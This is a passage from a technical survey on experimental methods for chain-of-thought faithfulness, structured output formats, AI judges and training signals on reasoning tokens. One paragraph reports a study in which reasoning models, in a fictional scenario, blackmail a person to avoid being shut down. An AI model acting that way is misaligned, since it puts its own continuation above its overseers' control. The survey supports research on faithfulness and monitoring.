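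The edits also give conflicting results. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared the results of several edits with human labels of whether each trace was faithful, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. On AQuA, kappa for mistake insertion was 0.54 for traces from Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.11 for traces from Qwen2.5-7B. For truncation, it was 0.34 for the Llama model and −0.05 for GPT-4o. A test whose agreement with human labels varies this much between models is a poor basis for comparing models, even though the labels don't establish what happens inside a network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that optimizing for one of these tests does not consistently improve results on the others.

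Another weakness is the selection of questions. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) keeps only those the model answered correctly, and describes this as standard practice. This filter avoids confusing bad reasoning with failure at the task. But auditors often care most about traces that lead to wrong answers, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that detection based on such metrics fails where models are wrong. Extending results from correct answers to wrong ones therefore requires a separate test.

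Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *CRoS*. Truncation removes information and mistake insertion adds false information, so an answer might change because the model has different information to work with. They instead reorder the steps, keeping the content of each, and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes.

Their training results support the objection. When they rewarded a small Gemma model for correct answers that were also sensitive to truncation, it scored 34.2% on unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 37.0% for the untrained model and 41.8% for a model rewarded for correctness alone. Evidently a trace can do well on the truncation test without being good reasoning. A low score on the reordering test, meanwhile, doesn't mean that the steps were useless. In the shuffling experiments by Chen and colleagues, the order of the lines in a finished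 trace had little effect on the models reading it.

### The answer line

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows how badly a stated answer at the end of a trace can distort corruption tests.

Garcia gave models finished solutions to GSM8K word problems, most of which end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". To corrupt a third of a solution, a program swapped plus and minus signs and added one to numbers. The model then read the question and the corrupted solution and gave an answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

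| What the model saw | Answer sentence present | Answer sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact solution | 97% | 96% |
| First third corrupted | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third corrupted | 97% | 90% |
| Last third corrupted | 21% | 92% |
| Question only | 6% | 6% |

The large drop from corrupting the last third, shown in the middle column, was mostly due to the answer being written there. When Garcia removed the answer sentence and kept all the working, that drop shrank from 0.76 to 0.04, and the middle third became the most sensitive. The middle column is therefore poor evidence that the answer depends almost entirely on the last steps of the reasoning. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 0.76 comes from 100 or 300 questions, but the difference between the two results is too large for that to matter.

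A second experiment varied the working and the answer sentence independently. When the answer sentence was correct, the 3B model scored 100% with correct working and 95% with corrupted working. When the answer sentence was wrong, it scored 40% with correct working and 2% with corrupted working. The answer sentence had the larger effect, but the working also mattered. Correct working raised the score by 38 points when the answer sentence was wrong, but by only 5 points when it was correct.

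Larger Qwen2.5 models were less likely to follow a wrong last line. When the working was correct but the last line was wrong, the 7B model gave the wrong answer 59% of the time, the 14B model 6%, and the 32B model 1%. Size doesn't fully explain this, because two other 14B models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, followed the wrong line 30% and 48% of the time, though Qwen3-14B took a differently worded version of the test. Position also mattered, since Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question.

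*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found a related pattern in other models. Cutting off the end of a trace generally did less damage than inserting an error there, and models often copied a plausible wrong value directly.

Garcia proposes three checks for anyone running a corruption test.

In the **question-only control**, the model answers without the trace. If it does about as well as it does with the trace, it may be answering from the question, and its resistance to corruption is not evidence about the trace. The 3B model passed this check on GSM8K, scoring 6% without the trace and 97% with it. It failed on a set of 60 harder problems, scoring 8% without the trace and 18% with it, a gap that could easily be chance.

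The format check records where the trace states its answer. If the answer is always in the last line, the experimenter should rerun the test without that line.

The **sweep over all positions** corrupts the beginning, middle and end of the solution separately, because testing only the end can miss most of the model's dependence on the solution. In the 60 harder problems, the solutions define the important quantities at the start and never state the answer at the end. Phi-3-mini scored 80% on these problems with an intact solution, 70% with the last third corrupted, and 3% with the first third corrupted.

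Removing an answer line can cause other problems. In one version, Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers. A plainer replacement fixed most of this, but the model still scored only 27% on uncorrupted traces, compared with 61% when the answer line was present. Experimenters should check the score on uncorrupted traces after every format change and read some of the outputs.

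Garcia describes one comparison as a replication of the GSM8K protocol of Lanham and colleagues, but Lanham and colleagues' eight tasks did not include GSM8K. Their mistake test also deleted everything after the mistake and had the model write a new ending, so the model had no old answer line to copy. Their truncation test is more vulnerable to answer copying. Cutting the last sentence usually removes the stated answer, so if agreement rises near the end of the trace, part of the rise may come from that sentence alone. Removing only the answer line from the full trace would show how much.

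### A study in which answer statements hardly mattered

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) seems at first to contradict Garcia. Wang and Wei had one model write a trace, gave it to a second model (sometimes another copy of the first), and asked the second model for the answer. The models came from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and the main tests were multiple-choice questions on professional subjects, logic and medicine.

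They then deleted every sentence that stated an answer, which removed 3% to 11% of the words. In the model pairing they report, accuracy did not change detectably on the professional and medical questions and fell by about half a point on the logic questions. When they removed more and more text from the end, accuracy declined smoothly. It should have dropped sharply if the model had been relying on a conclusion near the end.

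Wang and Wei deleted a true statement, while Garcia's corruption usually made it false. Deleting the statement also did little harm to Garcia's 3B model, which fell from 97% to 96%. A model can apparently do without an answer line and still rely on a false one. The 7B model's fall from 61% to 27% fits this explanation less well, though the replacement sentence may have contributed.

The tasks also differed. On a multiple-choice medical question, a trace can include a long discussion of the correct diagnosis without the words "the answer is C", and the reader can match that discussion to the options. A word problem has no options to match, and its answer may appear only once or twice. Wang and Wei tested for such matching by replacing words from the correct option with words from a wrong one. Accuracy fell, but the model chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time, so simple word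 matching is not the main explanation.

They also tested what a finished trace contributes. In one pairing, the second model scored 49.9% with no trace, 84.2% with the full trace, 83.5% with its sentences shuffled, and 69.6% with all its words shuffled. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit. The trace evidently supplied useful content, in short phrases that survive shuffling.

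These results cover only how models read a finished trace. Garcia tested writing separately by stopping Qwen2.5-3B after each step of its own solution and requiring an answer. Accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% at the end. Of the problems it eventually got right, the model could answer fewer than 4% correctly after the first step. This small model seems to need its steps when writing a solution, even though it copies the last line when reading a finished one.

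### Decisions that form early

A model can't answer a school arithmetic problem early unless it can do the sum without writing out the steps. It might be able to decide early whether to refuse a request, since it has read the whole request before it starts to think. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, with thousands of harmful requests and harmless ones that models might wrongly refuse.

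Researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse a request, using the model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning trace. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. A classifier that saw only the text of that first token did little better than chance.

The team then cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight final responses from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of responses that were refusals. This is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut. Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking mostly completes a course set early on.

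Low disagreement shows only that the outcome is predictable. A model that reliably multiplies two large numbers would also reach the same answer from almost any starting point, but it might still need every line of working. Two of the team's other tests are more direct.

One experiment compared models' decisions with and without thinking. The majority decision was the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where thinking changed decisions, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

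In the other, they looked for places where a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They cut the trace before and after each switch and sampled 100 responses from each cut. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the final decision. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of responses already agreed. When a switch had a significant effect, it nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested.

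This is good evidence that much of the apparent deliberation in these traces makes little difference, but the text of a trace can still affect the decision. The team also tested a defense that adds a short safety reminder to the start of the trace. In Olmo, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 49%, even though the model's decision was predictable when nobody interfered. The models were fairly small and the study covers only refusals, so the results may differ for larger models and harder judgments.

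Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for early commitment to an answer on mathematics, logic and science questions. They used each model's internal states to estimate when it had settled on an answer, and compared that point with when the answer first appeared in the trace. Across nine models, the two agreed on about 62% of steps. In the most common mismatch, the trace continued after the estimate had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, though Li and colleagues caution that these steps may still contribute something their estimate doesn't capture.

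### Why an unchanged answer does not prove the trace was idle

A model can depend on the working even when corrupting part of it barely changes the score. In Garcia's data, Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% from the question alone and 100% when it also had the intact working with the answer line removed. It still scored at least 98% whichever third of the working Garcia corrupted, presumably because it could repair the damage using the question and the rest of the solution.

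Models can reach the correct answer without openly correcting an error in their reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into traces for GSM8K problems. Models from the R1 family left the error in the trace but still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. The study's checks suggest that the models were not just ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly recovered from 43% of the errors on GSM8K and 82% on harder problems.

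A stronger model can look less dependent on its trace just because it is better at catching and repairing errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that inserted errors lowered success by an average of 78% in models under 30 billion parameters and 42% in larger ones, and had no meaningful effect on DeepSeek-R1. Ranking these models by how often their answers changed would make R1 look the least dependent on its trace, even though a model has to read the trace to catch an error in it.

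An edit can also fail because the model would be unlikely to write the new text at that point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied reasoning-trained models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into traces that led to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other traces had effects close to zero. The team then had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the target meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail completely. Testing only handwritten edits would have led to the wrong conclusion that such thoughts don't matter.

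Deleting a sentence has a similar weakness, because the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the text until the idea stayed out of the whole trace, and only then compared outcomes. Simple deletion had made every type of sentence look about equally important. Once the idea stayed out, sentences that formed a plan looked more important than other types, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

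A changed calculation can still lead to the same answer choice. In Lanham and colleagues' TV example, the model continued from the inserted 20% and calculated 6%, which was not among the choices. It picked 4.67%, so the test recorded a change. But the nearest choice was 7.2%, the original answer. If the model had picked that, the test would have counted the trace as ignored even though the mistake had altered every later step.

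To argue that a model's answer doesn't depend on its reasoning trace, an experimenter needs several consistent results. The model should do as well from the question alone, the probability of its answer should barely change under any edit, and replacements that the model wrote itself should have no more effect than handwritten ones. If an edit does change the answer, the experimenter should check why, since the model may only have copied a wrong number from the last line of the trace.

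## Comparing free-form and structured rationales

An experimenter can also change the form of the reasoning before the model writes it, for example by asking for JSON instead of prose. Published comparisons of free-form and structured rationales often change several things at once, so a lower score may have little to do with the syntax.

### Four features of structure

A structured rationale can differ from a free-form one in its required content, syntax, order and enforcement. Required content is what the model must cover, such as a list of known values or a final check. Syntax is the notation, such as JSON or XML. Order is whether the reasons come before or after the answer. Enforcement is whether software prevents the model from breaking the format or the prompt only contains an instruction to follow it.

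The required structure is usually enforced with grammar-constrained decoding. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would make the reply invalid to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Suppose a model would start its reply with "Let" 90% of the time and with an opening brace 2% of the time. If only the brace is valid, its probability becomes 100%, and the model has to continue from an opening it would rarely have produced.

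The arms below change one feature at a time.

| Arm | Instruction after the question | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "Explain your reasoning, then give the answer." | |
| Content | "List the known values, show each step and check the result. Then give the answer." | Baseline |
| Syntax | "Reply in JSON with two fields, reasoning and then answer." | Baseline |
| Order | "Give the answer, then explain your reasoning." | Baseline |
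| Enforcement | The syntax arm's instruction, plus software that blocks invalid JSON | Syntax |

These five arms can't detect interactions, such as whether putting the answer first hurts performance more in JSON than in prose. Crossing the features fully takes twelve arms: two levels of content, two orders, and three levels of notation (prose, JSON on request, and enforced JSON). An experimenter who knows that the reasons will come first can drop the order factor and run six. None of these arms should use a schema with only an answer field, because that also removes the scratchpad.

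### Reasons that come after the answer

Most language models write from left to right, so reasons written after an answer can't have produced it. They may still accurately describe the computation behind it, but editing or deleting them could not have changed the answer.

The instruction to explain can affect the answer even when the reasons come afterward, because the model reads the instruction before answering. Comparing an answer-then-reasons arm with an answer-only arm measures this effect. In the LaMDA experiment by Wei and colleagues, the two arms scored almost the same.

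Asking for the answer before the reasoning can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested models with both orders. They report that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by up to 67% in relative terms when the answer came first. Its answer-first accuracy on GSM8K was only about 23%. An experimenter can create this condition by accident, because sorting a schema's fields alphabetically puts "answer" before "reasoning".

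Yu and colleagues also tested LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which doesn't have to write from left to right. Such models start with a blank reply and fill in tokens over many steps, usually the ones they are most confident about first, so they can work out the reasoning before filling in an answer that appears above it. LLaDA-8B lost at most 14% of its accuracy when the answer came first. It filled in the answer after about 10 of 256 steps on the simplest arithmetic problems and after about 203 on the hardest. A hidden reasoning trace similarly lets an ordinary model reason before it writes a reply that starts with the answer.

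Order can also change without anyone editing the rationale's format. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away to wash a car. With a ten-line prompt that required four steps (situation, task, action, result), the model correctly said to drive in all 20 trials. When Jo put the same four steps inside two versions of an interview-coaching prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with the other.

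The longer prompt included the instruction "lead with specifics", and in one reply the model first recommended walking, then worked through the steps and recognized that the car had to be there. That reply fits an explanation based on the order of conclusion and reasoning. But the longer prompt also added a persona, a user profile and many other rules, and the study used only one question. Adding one sentence to the short prompt, asking for the conclusion first, would test the effect of order alone.

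### The cost of asking for a format

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. It compared each of JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX with free text, using six open-weight and four closed models. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500), difficult science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and open-ended writing.

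Each prompt contained a formal description of the format, worked examples, or both. For each prompt, the team ran one arm in which the model could break the format and another in which software enforced it. Every schema put a reasoning field before the answer, so the order of reasoning and answer did not vary.

For the open-weight models, this gave 144 comparisons with free text, covering six models, three reasoning tasks, four formats, and enforcement on or off. Using McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one arm got right and the other got wrong, Lee and colleagues found significant differences in 76 comparisons, of which 72 were losses. If formats had no effect, about seven comparisons would have reached significance by chance, with gains and losses about equally common. Mathematics accounted for 40 of the losses and logic puzzles for 26. GPQA accounted for only six, but it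 has 198 questions while the other two tasks have 500 each, so small effects are harder to detect on it.

Most of the loss came from the request. These are averages across the open-weight models and the three reasoning tasks:

| | Replies in a valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

The request lowered the average score by 4.2 points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Better software for enforcing formats could therefore recover only a small part of the average loss.

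Some models differ sharply from this average. Olmo-3-7B lost 3.5 points when asked for a format and 6.7 when software also enforced it, so enforcement caused nearly half of its loss. GPT-5.4-nano, a closed model, lost almost nothing on mathematics when asked for XML, but enforcing XML cut its score from 88.9% to 29.5%. Under enforcement, it wrote placeholders instead of the working and the answer. Enforcing JSON did not cause a similar drop, probably because OpenAI had trained the model on JSON.

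Lee and colleagues also report that when the prompt requested a format, models missed 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. The team drew only one random sample per question in each arm, so many answers would have changed in a second free-text run too. The 24% figure also leaves out gains. It amounts to about 15 of the 61.5 points scored in free text, but the net loss was only 4 points, so models must have gained about 11 points on questions they had missed in free text. Repeating the free-text arm would show how many of these changes are sampling noise.

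The scoring rule also had a large effect on the results. The team first tried to parse each structured reply and, if that failed, searched the text for an answer. This worked for multiple-choice letters, but in mathematics the program still missed correct answers because of their markup or harmless differences, such as "10%" where the answer key had "10". It wrongly rejected about 10% of Markdown replies but only 3% of free-text ones. When a judge model compared each reply with the answer key instead, the average loss in mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so parsing errors had caused about a third of the apparent loss from formatting.

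Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, averaged one to three points better when asked for a format than in free text. The fourth, the older GPT-5-nano, averaged five points worse. The closed models did not all gain for the same reason, but some gains elsewhere in the data clearly came from required content. For example, Olmo-3.1-32B guessed without reasoning on 16% of the logic puzzles in free text, and a required reasoning field prevented this.

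Letting models reason before formatting recovered much of the loss. In one version, the model answered in free text and a second call converted the answer into the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Switching on the model's thinking mode instead improved results in 43 comparisons and worsened them in 11, but it did not fix the loss in writing quality.

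The two-call result is hard to interpret because the formatted answers often score higher than the original free-text answers. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B scored about seven points above its free-text baseline after the second call. Recovering the accuracy lost to a format can only bring a model back to its baseline, so the second call must have done something else, such as finishing or correcting the first answer. An arm in which the second call rewrites the answer in plain prose would measure that extra benefit.

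### Does the cost depend on spare capacity?

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that formats do serious harm only when a task already takes up most of a model's capacity. On this account, tracking brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with solving the problem.

The main JSON prompt was much more demanding than a pair of fields for reasoning and answer. It asked for a restatement of the problem, an estimate of its difficulty, the units of every value, possible pitfalls, a check on every step and an alternative method. A control prompt asked for essentially the same content in ordinary prose under plain headings. Comparing the two separates syntax from content. These are the scores on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, averaged over three runs:

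| | Brief request to reason | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra content lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and JSON lowered it by another 28. On the easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

However, Haiku's large loss came mostly from the limit on reply length. At 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON replies reached the limit, and nearly all of those were wrong. At 8,192 tokens, its JSON score rose to 84.0%, above the 80.7% for detailed prose under the original limit. JSON syntax may therefore not have lowered Haiku's score once it had room to finish. Running the prose arm with the larger limit would show whether this is true.

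GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence for the capacity account. None of its replies reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its JSON score only from 34% to 36%.

Fan then varied the schema's complexity. With only a reasoning field and an answer field, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o-mini 58.3%, about the same as or better than they did without JSON. With the full schema, they scored 55.3% and 36.3%. The larger schemas also require more content and have longer prompts and deeper nesting, so this trend doesn't isolate the effect of syntax.

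With the smallest schema, which had only an answer field, GPT-4o fell from 56.3% to 17.0%, as expected without a scratchpad, but Haiku scored 89.7%. Haiku probably reasoned outside the JSON, since it is unlikely to have solved competition problems at its usual rate without writing any working. The scoring rule would still have accepted its answers because it falls back on the last number in a reply. Counting the tokens outside the schema would have shown whether this happened.

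In another arm, models were told to reason freely before producing JSON. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. But the JSON had only three main fields, far fewer than the full schema. Small schemas caused these models little loss even when the JSON was not delayed, so some of the recovery may come from having less to fill in. A fair test of the delay would use the full schema in both arms.

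The claim that strong models are unaffected also needs more support. Sonnet scored 93% with the full schema in one batch, then 60% and 63% when Fan repeated that condition later. Its scores without JSON and with the smaller schemas stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how the provider was running the model, not to the format. But only the full-schema scores fell, so the later version of Sonnet evidently had trouble with that format. On 133 AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% without JSON to 91.0% with it. It missed ten problems it had solved without JSON and solved three it had missed, a difference that could be chance.

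### Separating the two explanations

The two papers agree that a model should usually reason before filling in a complex format, and both found that Haiku 4.5 lost no performance with a small schema. They differ over what predicts a loss. Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to the format request itself, which some models have become resistant to for reasons that remain unclear. Fan argues that the loss depends on how close the task comes to the model's limits.

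The first paper's data offer a rough test of the second paper's capacity account. Fan reports that formats have negligible effects where a model normally scores above 90% and the largest effects where it scores below 70%. Yet Olmo-3.1-32B, which scored 91.4% on MATH-500 in free text, lost between four and five points when asked for any of the four formats. On GPQA, where it scored 53.7%, the losses ranged from almost nothing to five points. This counts against a simple version of the account but doesn't refute it, because the mathematics problems require longer derivations and GPQA questions are multiple-choice.

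Accuracy may also be a poor measure of spare capacity. Sonnet and Haiku had nearly the same accuracy on the hard MATH problems, but on those that both solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Token use might predict how much a format hurts performance better than accuracy does. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure token use in free text and state the prediction before running the structured arms.

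A cleaner experiment would use one open-weight model and one source of problems, sorted by how often the model solves them in free text. The model would answer each problem with a small and a large schema and with a prose control for each, under an output limit high enough that almost no reply gets cut off. The capacity account predicts that accuracy with JSON will be almost the same as with the prose control on problems the model nearly always solves, and further below it on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

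Alternatively, a request for JSON may prompt the model to write different, often shorter, working. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured replies were shorter than their free-text counterparts, with a median reduction of 162 tokens across all pairs. If this explains the loss, its size should depend on how much the working changes, even among equally difficult problems. The experimenter should use one set of runs to sort the problems by difficulty and another to measure the baseline. Otherwise, some problems will be put in the "nearly always solved" group by luck, and their scores will fall in the next run whatever the format.

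Another test is to fine-tune one copy of a model on solutions in JSON and another on the same solutions in prose. If the copies do equally well in free text but only the first does well in JSON, the second copy's poor JSON results are better explained by lack of practice than by lack of general ability. But practice might also make formatting less demanding, which would fit the capacity account, so the experimenter would need to specify beforehand what result would count against that account.

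### Reasons and verdicts in AI judges

An AI judge can give a verdict alone, reasons followed by a verdict, or a verdict followed by reasons. Comparing the first two formats measures how reasoning beforehand affects the verdict. The third gives a human reviewer reasons to read, but its verdicts should match those of the verdict-only format unless the instruction to justify a decision changes the decision.

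Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used thirteen judges to compare the first two arms. For each of 650 questions, a judge compared every pair among six answers in both orders. The instability score is the share of pairs on which the two judgments disagreed. The easy set used answers from six models of very different ability, and the hard set used six answers from the same model.

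Without written explanations, instability rose for ten of the thirteen judges on the easy pairs, but for only seven on the hard ones. Some changes on the hard pairs were large, with instability rising from 0.41 to 0.65 for Qwen3-30B and falling from 0.47 to 0.35 for DeepSeek-V3. These results only partly fit Feng and colleagues' suggestion that weaker judges need explanations and the best ones don't. GPT-4o-mini, the second least stable judge on hard pairs with explanations, became more stable without them, and the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed. Some of the judges, such as DeepSeek-R1, are also reasoning-trained, and telling them to give only a verdict doesn't stop them from reasoning first.

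Stability is also different from accuracy. A judge that called every pair a tie would score as perfectly stable but be useless. Across judges, instability correlated closely with error rates on questions with known answers, but this doesn't show that a prompt that makes one judge more stable also makes it more accurate. An ablation should include pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and report the share of ties in every arm.

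Requiring specific content in a rationale can itself help a judge. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair, the judge no longer had to choose new criteria for each comparison, and instability fell by 16%.

The order of fields matters in longer forms too. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges read explanations of why a system had denied a request. They rated whether the stated reasons were true, then whether changing the facts named would get the request allowed, and finally the explanation's overall quality. GPT-6 Luna's quality ratings had an AUROC of 0.94 when it answered all three questions together and 0.89 when it rated quality alone. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen good explanation above a bad one, and 0.5 is chance. Considering whether the request would be allowed had evidently improved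 the quality rating that followed. Earlier scores in a form can thus act as a rationale for the last one, so reordering or removing a field may change the other scores.

### Rationales that help a reader predict the model

All of these experiments measure how a rationale affects the model's answers. People also use rationales to predict how a model will behave, and a rationale can improve answers without helping with prediction, or the reverse. For example, a rationale written after an answer can't improve that answer, but it might still help someone predict the next one.

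*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured how much a rationale helps a reader predict a model's answer to a related question. It used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. A model answered the first question and gave a rationale. GPT-5-mini then predicted the same model's answer to the second question, once with the rationale and once without it. The rationale's value is the increase in predictions that exactly match the model's answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

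| Model being predicted | Gain from reasons written before the answer | Gain from reasons written after it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 points | 4.5 points |

In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the rationale, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would give a date. After reading in the rationale that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

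That rationale was useful mainly because it described the passage accurately, and a different model's rationale could have supplied the same information. Hong and Roth tested this by having the predictor use one model's rationale to predict another model's answers. Llama-3's reasoning added 24.0 points when predicting Llama-3's answers and an average of 18.2 when predicting the other two models' answers. Roughly three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the task, and at most a quarter from anything specific to Llama-3. A simulation test without this control would greatly overstate how much a rationale reveals about the model that wrote it.

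The form of the explanation also mattered here. The team used a separate method to find the sentence in the passage that most influenced each answer. Quoting that sentence in a fixed template added 10 to 17 points, while having another model rewrite the same evidence fluently added only about two. The predictor was always a language model, and human readers might benefit more from fluent prose.

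## Varying the training signal on reasoning tokens

Most of the experiments so far change a finished model's prompt, trace or output format. An experimenter can also study how training shapes the trace by training several copies of one checkpoint with different signals on the reasoning tokens.

An experimenter can choose separately whether the grader reads the trace and whether the weight updates act on its tokens.

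| | Updates act on trace and answer | Updates act on the answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Grader reads only the answer | Ordinary training on final answers | The trace is context that the model learns to use |
| Grader also reads the trace | A reward or penalty shapes the trace directly | The trace affects the score, but only the answer's tokens get the credit or blame |

A reward can also depend on the trace without assessing its meaning, as with a length penalty that only counts tokens. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with a penalty on long reasoning. On difficult science questions, a judge's rating of how complete and readable the traces were fell from 3.79 out of 4 to 3.48 over 200 training steps. A length penalty therefore belongs in the description of an arm.

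### Masking the loss in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning lowers a quantity called the loss, which is small when the model gives the target's tokens a high probability. A loss mask gives each token i a weight wᵢ of 1 if it counts and 0 if it doesn't:

L = −(1/Σwᵢ) × Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | earlier tokens)

The model still reads the masked tokens but isn't trained to write them. Baherwani and colleagues used this formula to fine-tune Qwen3-235B on outputs in which Claude Opus 4.5 had written filler before its answer. The loss counted every output token in some runs and only the tokens after "Answer:" in others. In both cases the model learned to write filler and its accuracy rose, but accuracy rose just as much when it wrote none, so the model hadn't learned to benefit from the filler.

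Masking the trace also gives the answer more weight in the loss. Suppose a target has 390 trace tokens and 10 answer tokens. Without a mask, each token has a weight of 1/400, so the answer makes up 2.5% of the total. With the trace masked, each answer token has a weight of 1/10, forty times as much. If the masked arm then gives better answers, the cause may be the answer's greater weight rather than the lack of training on the trace. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) treats this imbalance as a problem in ordinary fine-tuning, where long traces dominate the loss although the evaluation scores only the short answer. It weights the two parts separately.

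An ablation can use the same idea to keep the answer's weight fixed:

L = L(answer) + λ × L(trace)

The training loss is the average loss on the answer tokens plus λ times the average loss on the reasoning tokens, where λ is 0 in the masked arm and, say, 1 in the other. Many training methods rescale each update, which can still shrink the answer tokens' share of the update when λ is above 0, so it helps to record the loss on the answer tokens in both arms.

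The versions being compared also have to match in their other training settings. *Why2Speak* (2026) fine-tunes a model to decide whether to intervene. One version trains on the decision alone, while another keeps the model's own trace in the context and masks it from the loss. The masked version used half the learning rate, half the batch size and twice as many passes through the data, so any of these could explain a difference between the two. Its traces came from the base model before any supervision, because a model that already knows the answer would write a justification after the fact. It used only traces that led to the correct decision. This filter removes the cases the base model got wrong, so the decision-only version needs the same filter.

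Some studies remove the rationale from the target instead of masking it. *MathShikkha* (Ali and Hossain, 2026) fine-tuned four small models on Bangla mathematics problems, either on answers alone or on a rationale followed by the answer. Both conditions used the same data split and prompt masking. On held-out problems from the same collection, rationales raised the weakest model's accuracy by 18.6 points and made no significant difference to the other three. On an outside benchmark, they raised all four models' accuracy by 20 to 28 points over training on answers alone.

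However, each model answered the test questions in the format it had learned, so the models trained on rationales had a scratchpad at test time and wrote 15 to 52 times as many tokens on the held-out problems. Their gain on the outside benchmark might come from what they learned in training or from having room to reason at test time. Separating the two would require testing every model both with and without a scratchpad.

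Fine-tuning on data without traces can remove the behavior the experimenter wants to study. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning-trained models on chemistry answers that contained explanations but no separate trace. The models often stopped writing valid traces, though their answers remained plausible. Masking the loss where the missing trace would have gone prevented much of this collapse, because training did not reward the models for omitting the trace.

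Twist and colleagues sort responses by whether the trace is valid, empty, missing or cut off, which is a good manipulation check after any fine-tuning run. In several of their settings, accuracy among responses with valid traces stayed high while the share of such responses fell sharply. That accuracy may be misleading, because a model might keep producing valid traces only on the kinds of question that are easiest for it.

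### Why a reward for the answer also trains the trace

In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the expected reward. Let T be the direction that makes the trace's tokens more probable, added up over those tokens, and let O be the same for the answer's tokens:

T = Σ ∇log π(trace token), O = Σ ∇log π(answer token)

∇J = E[A × (T + O)]

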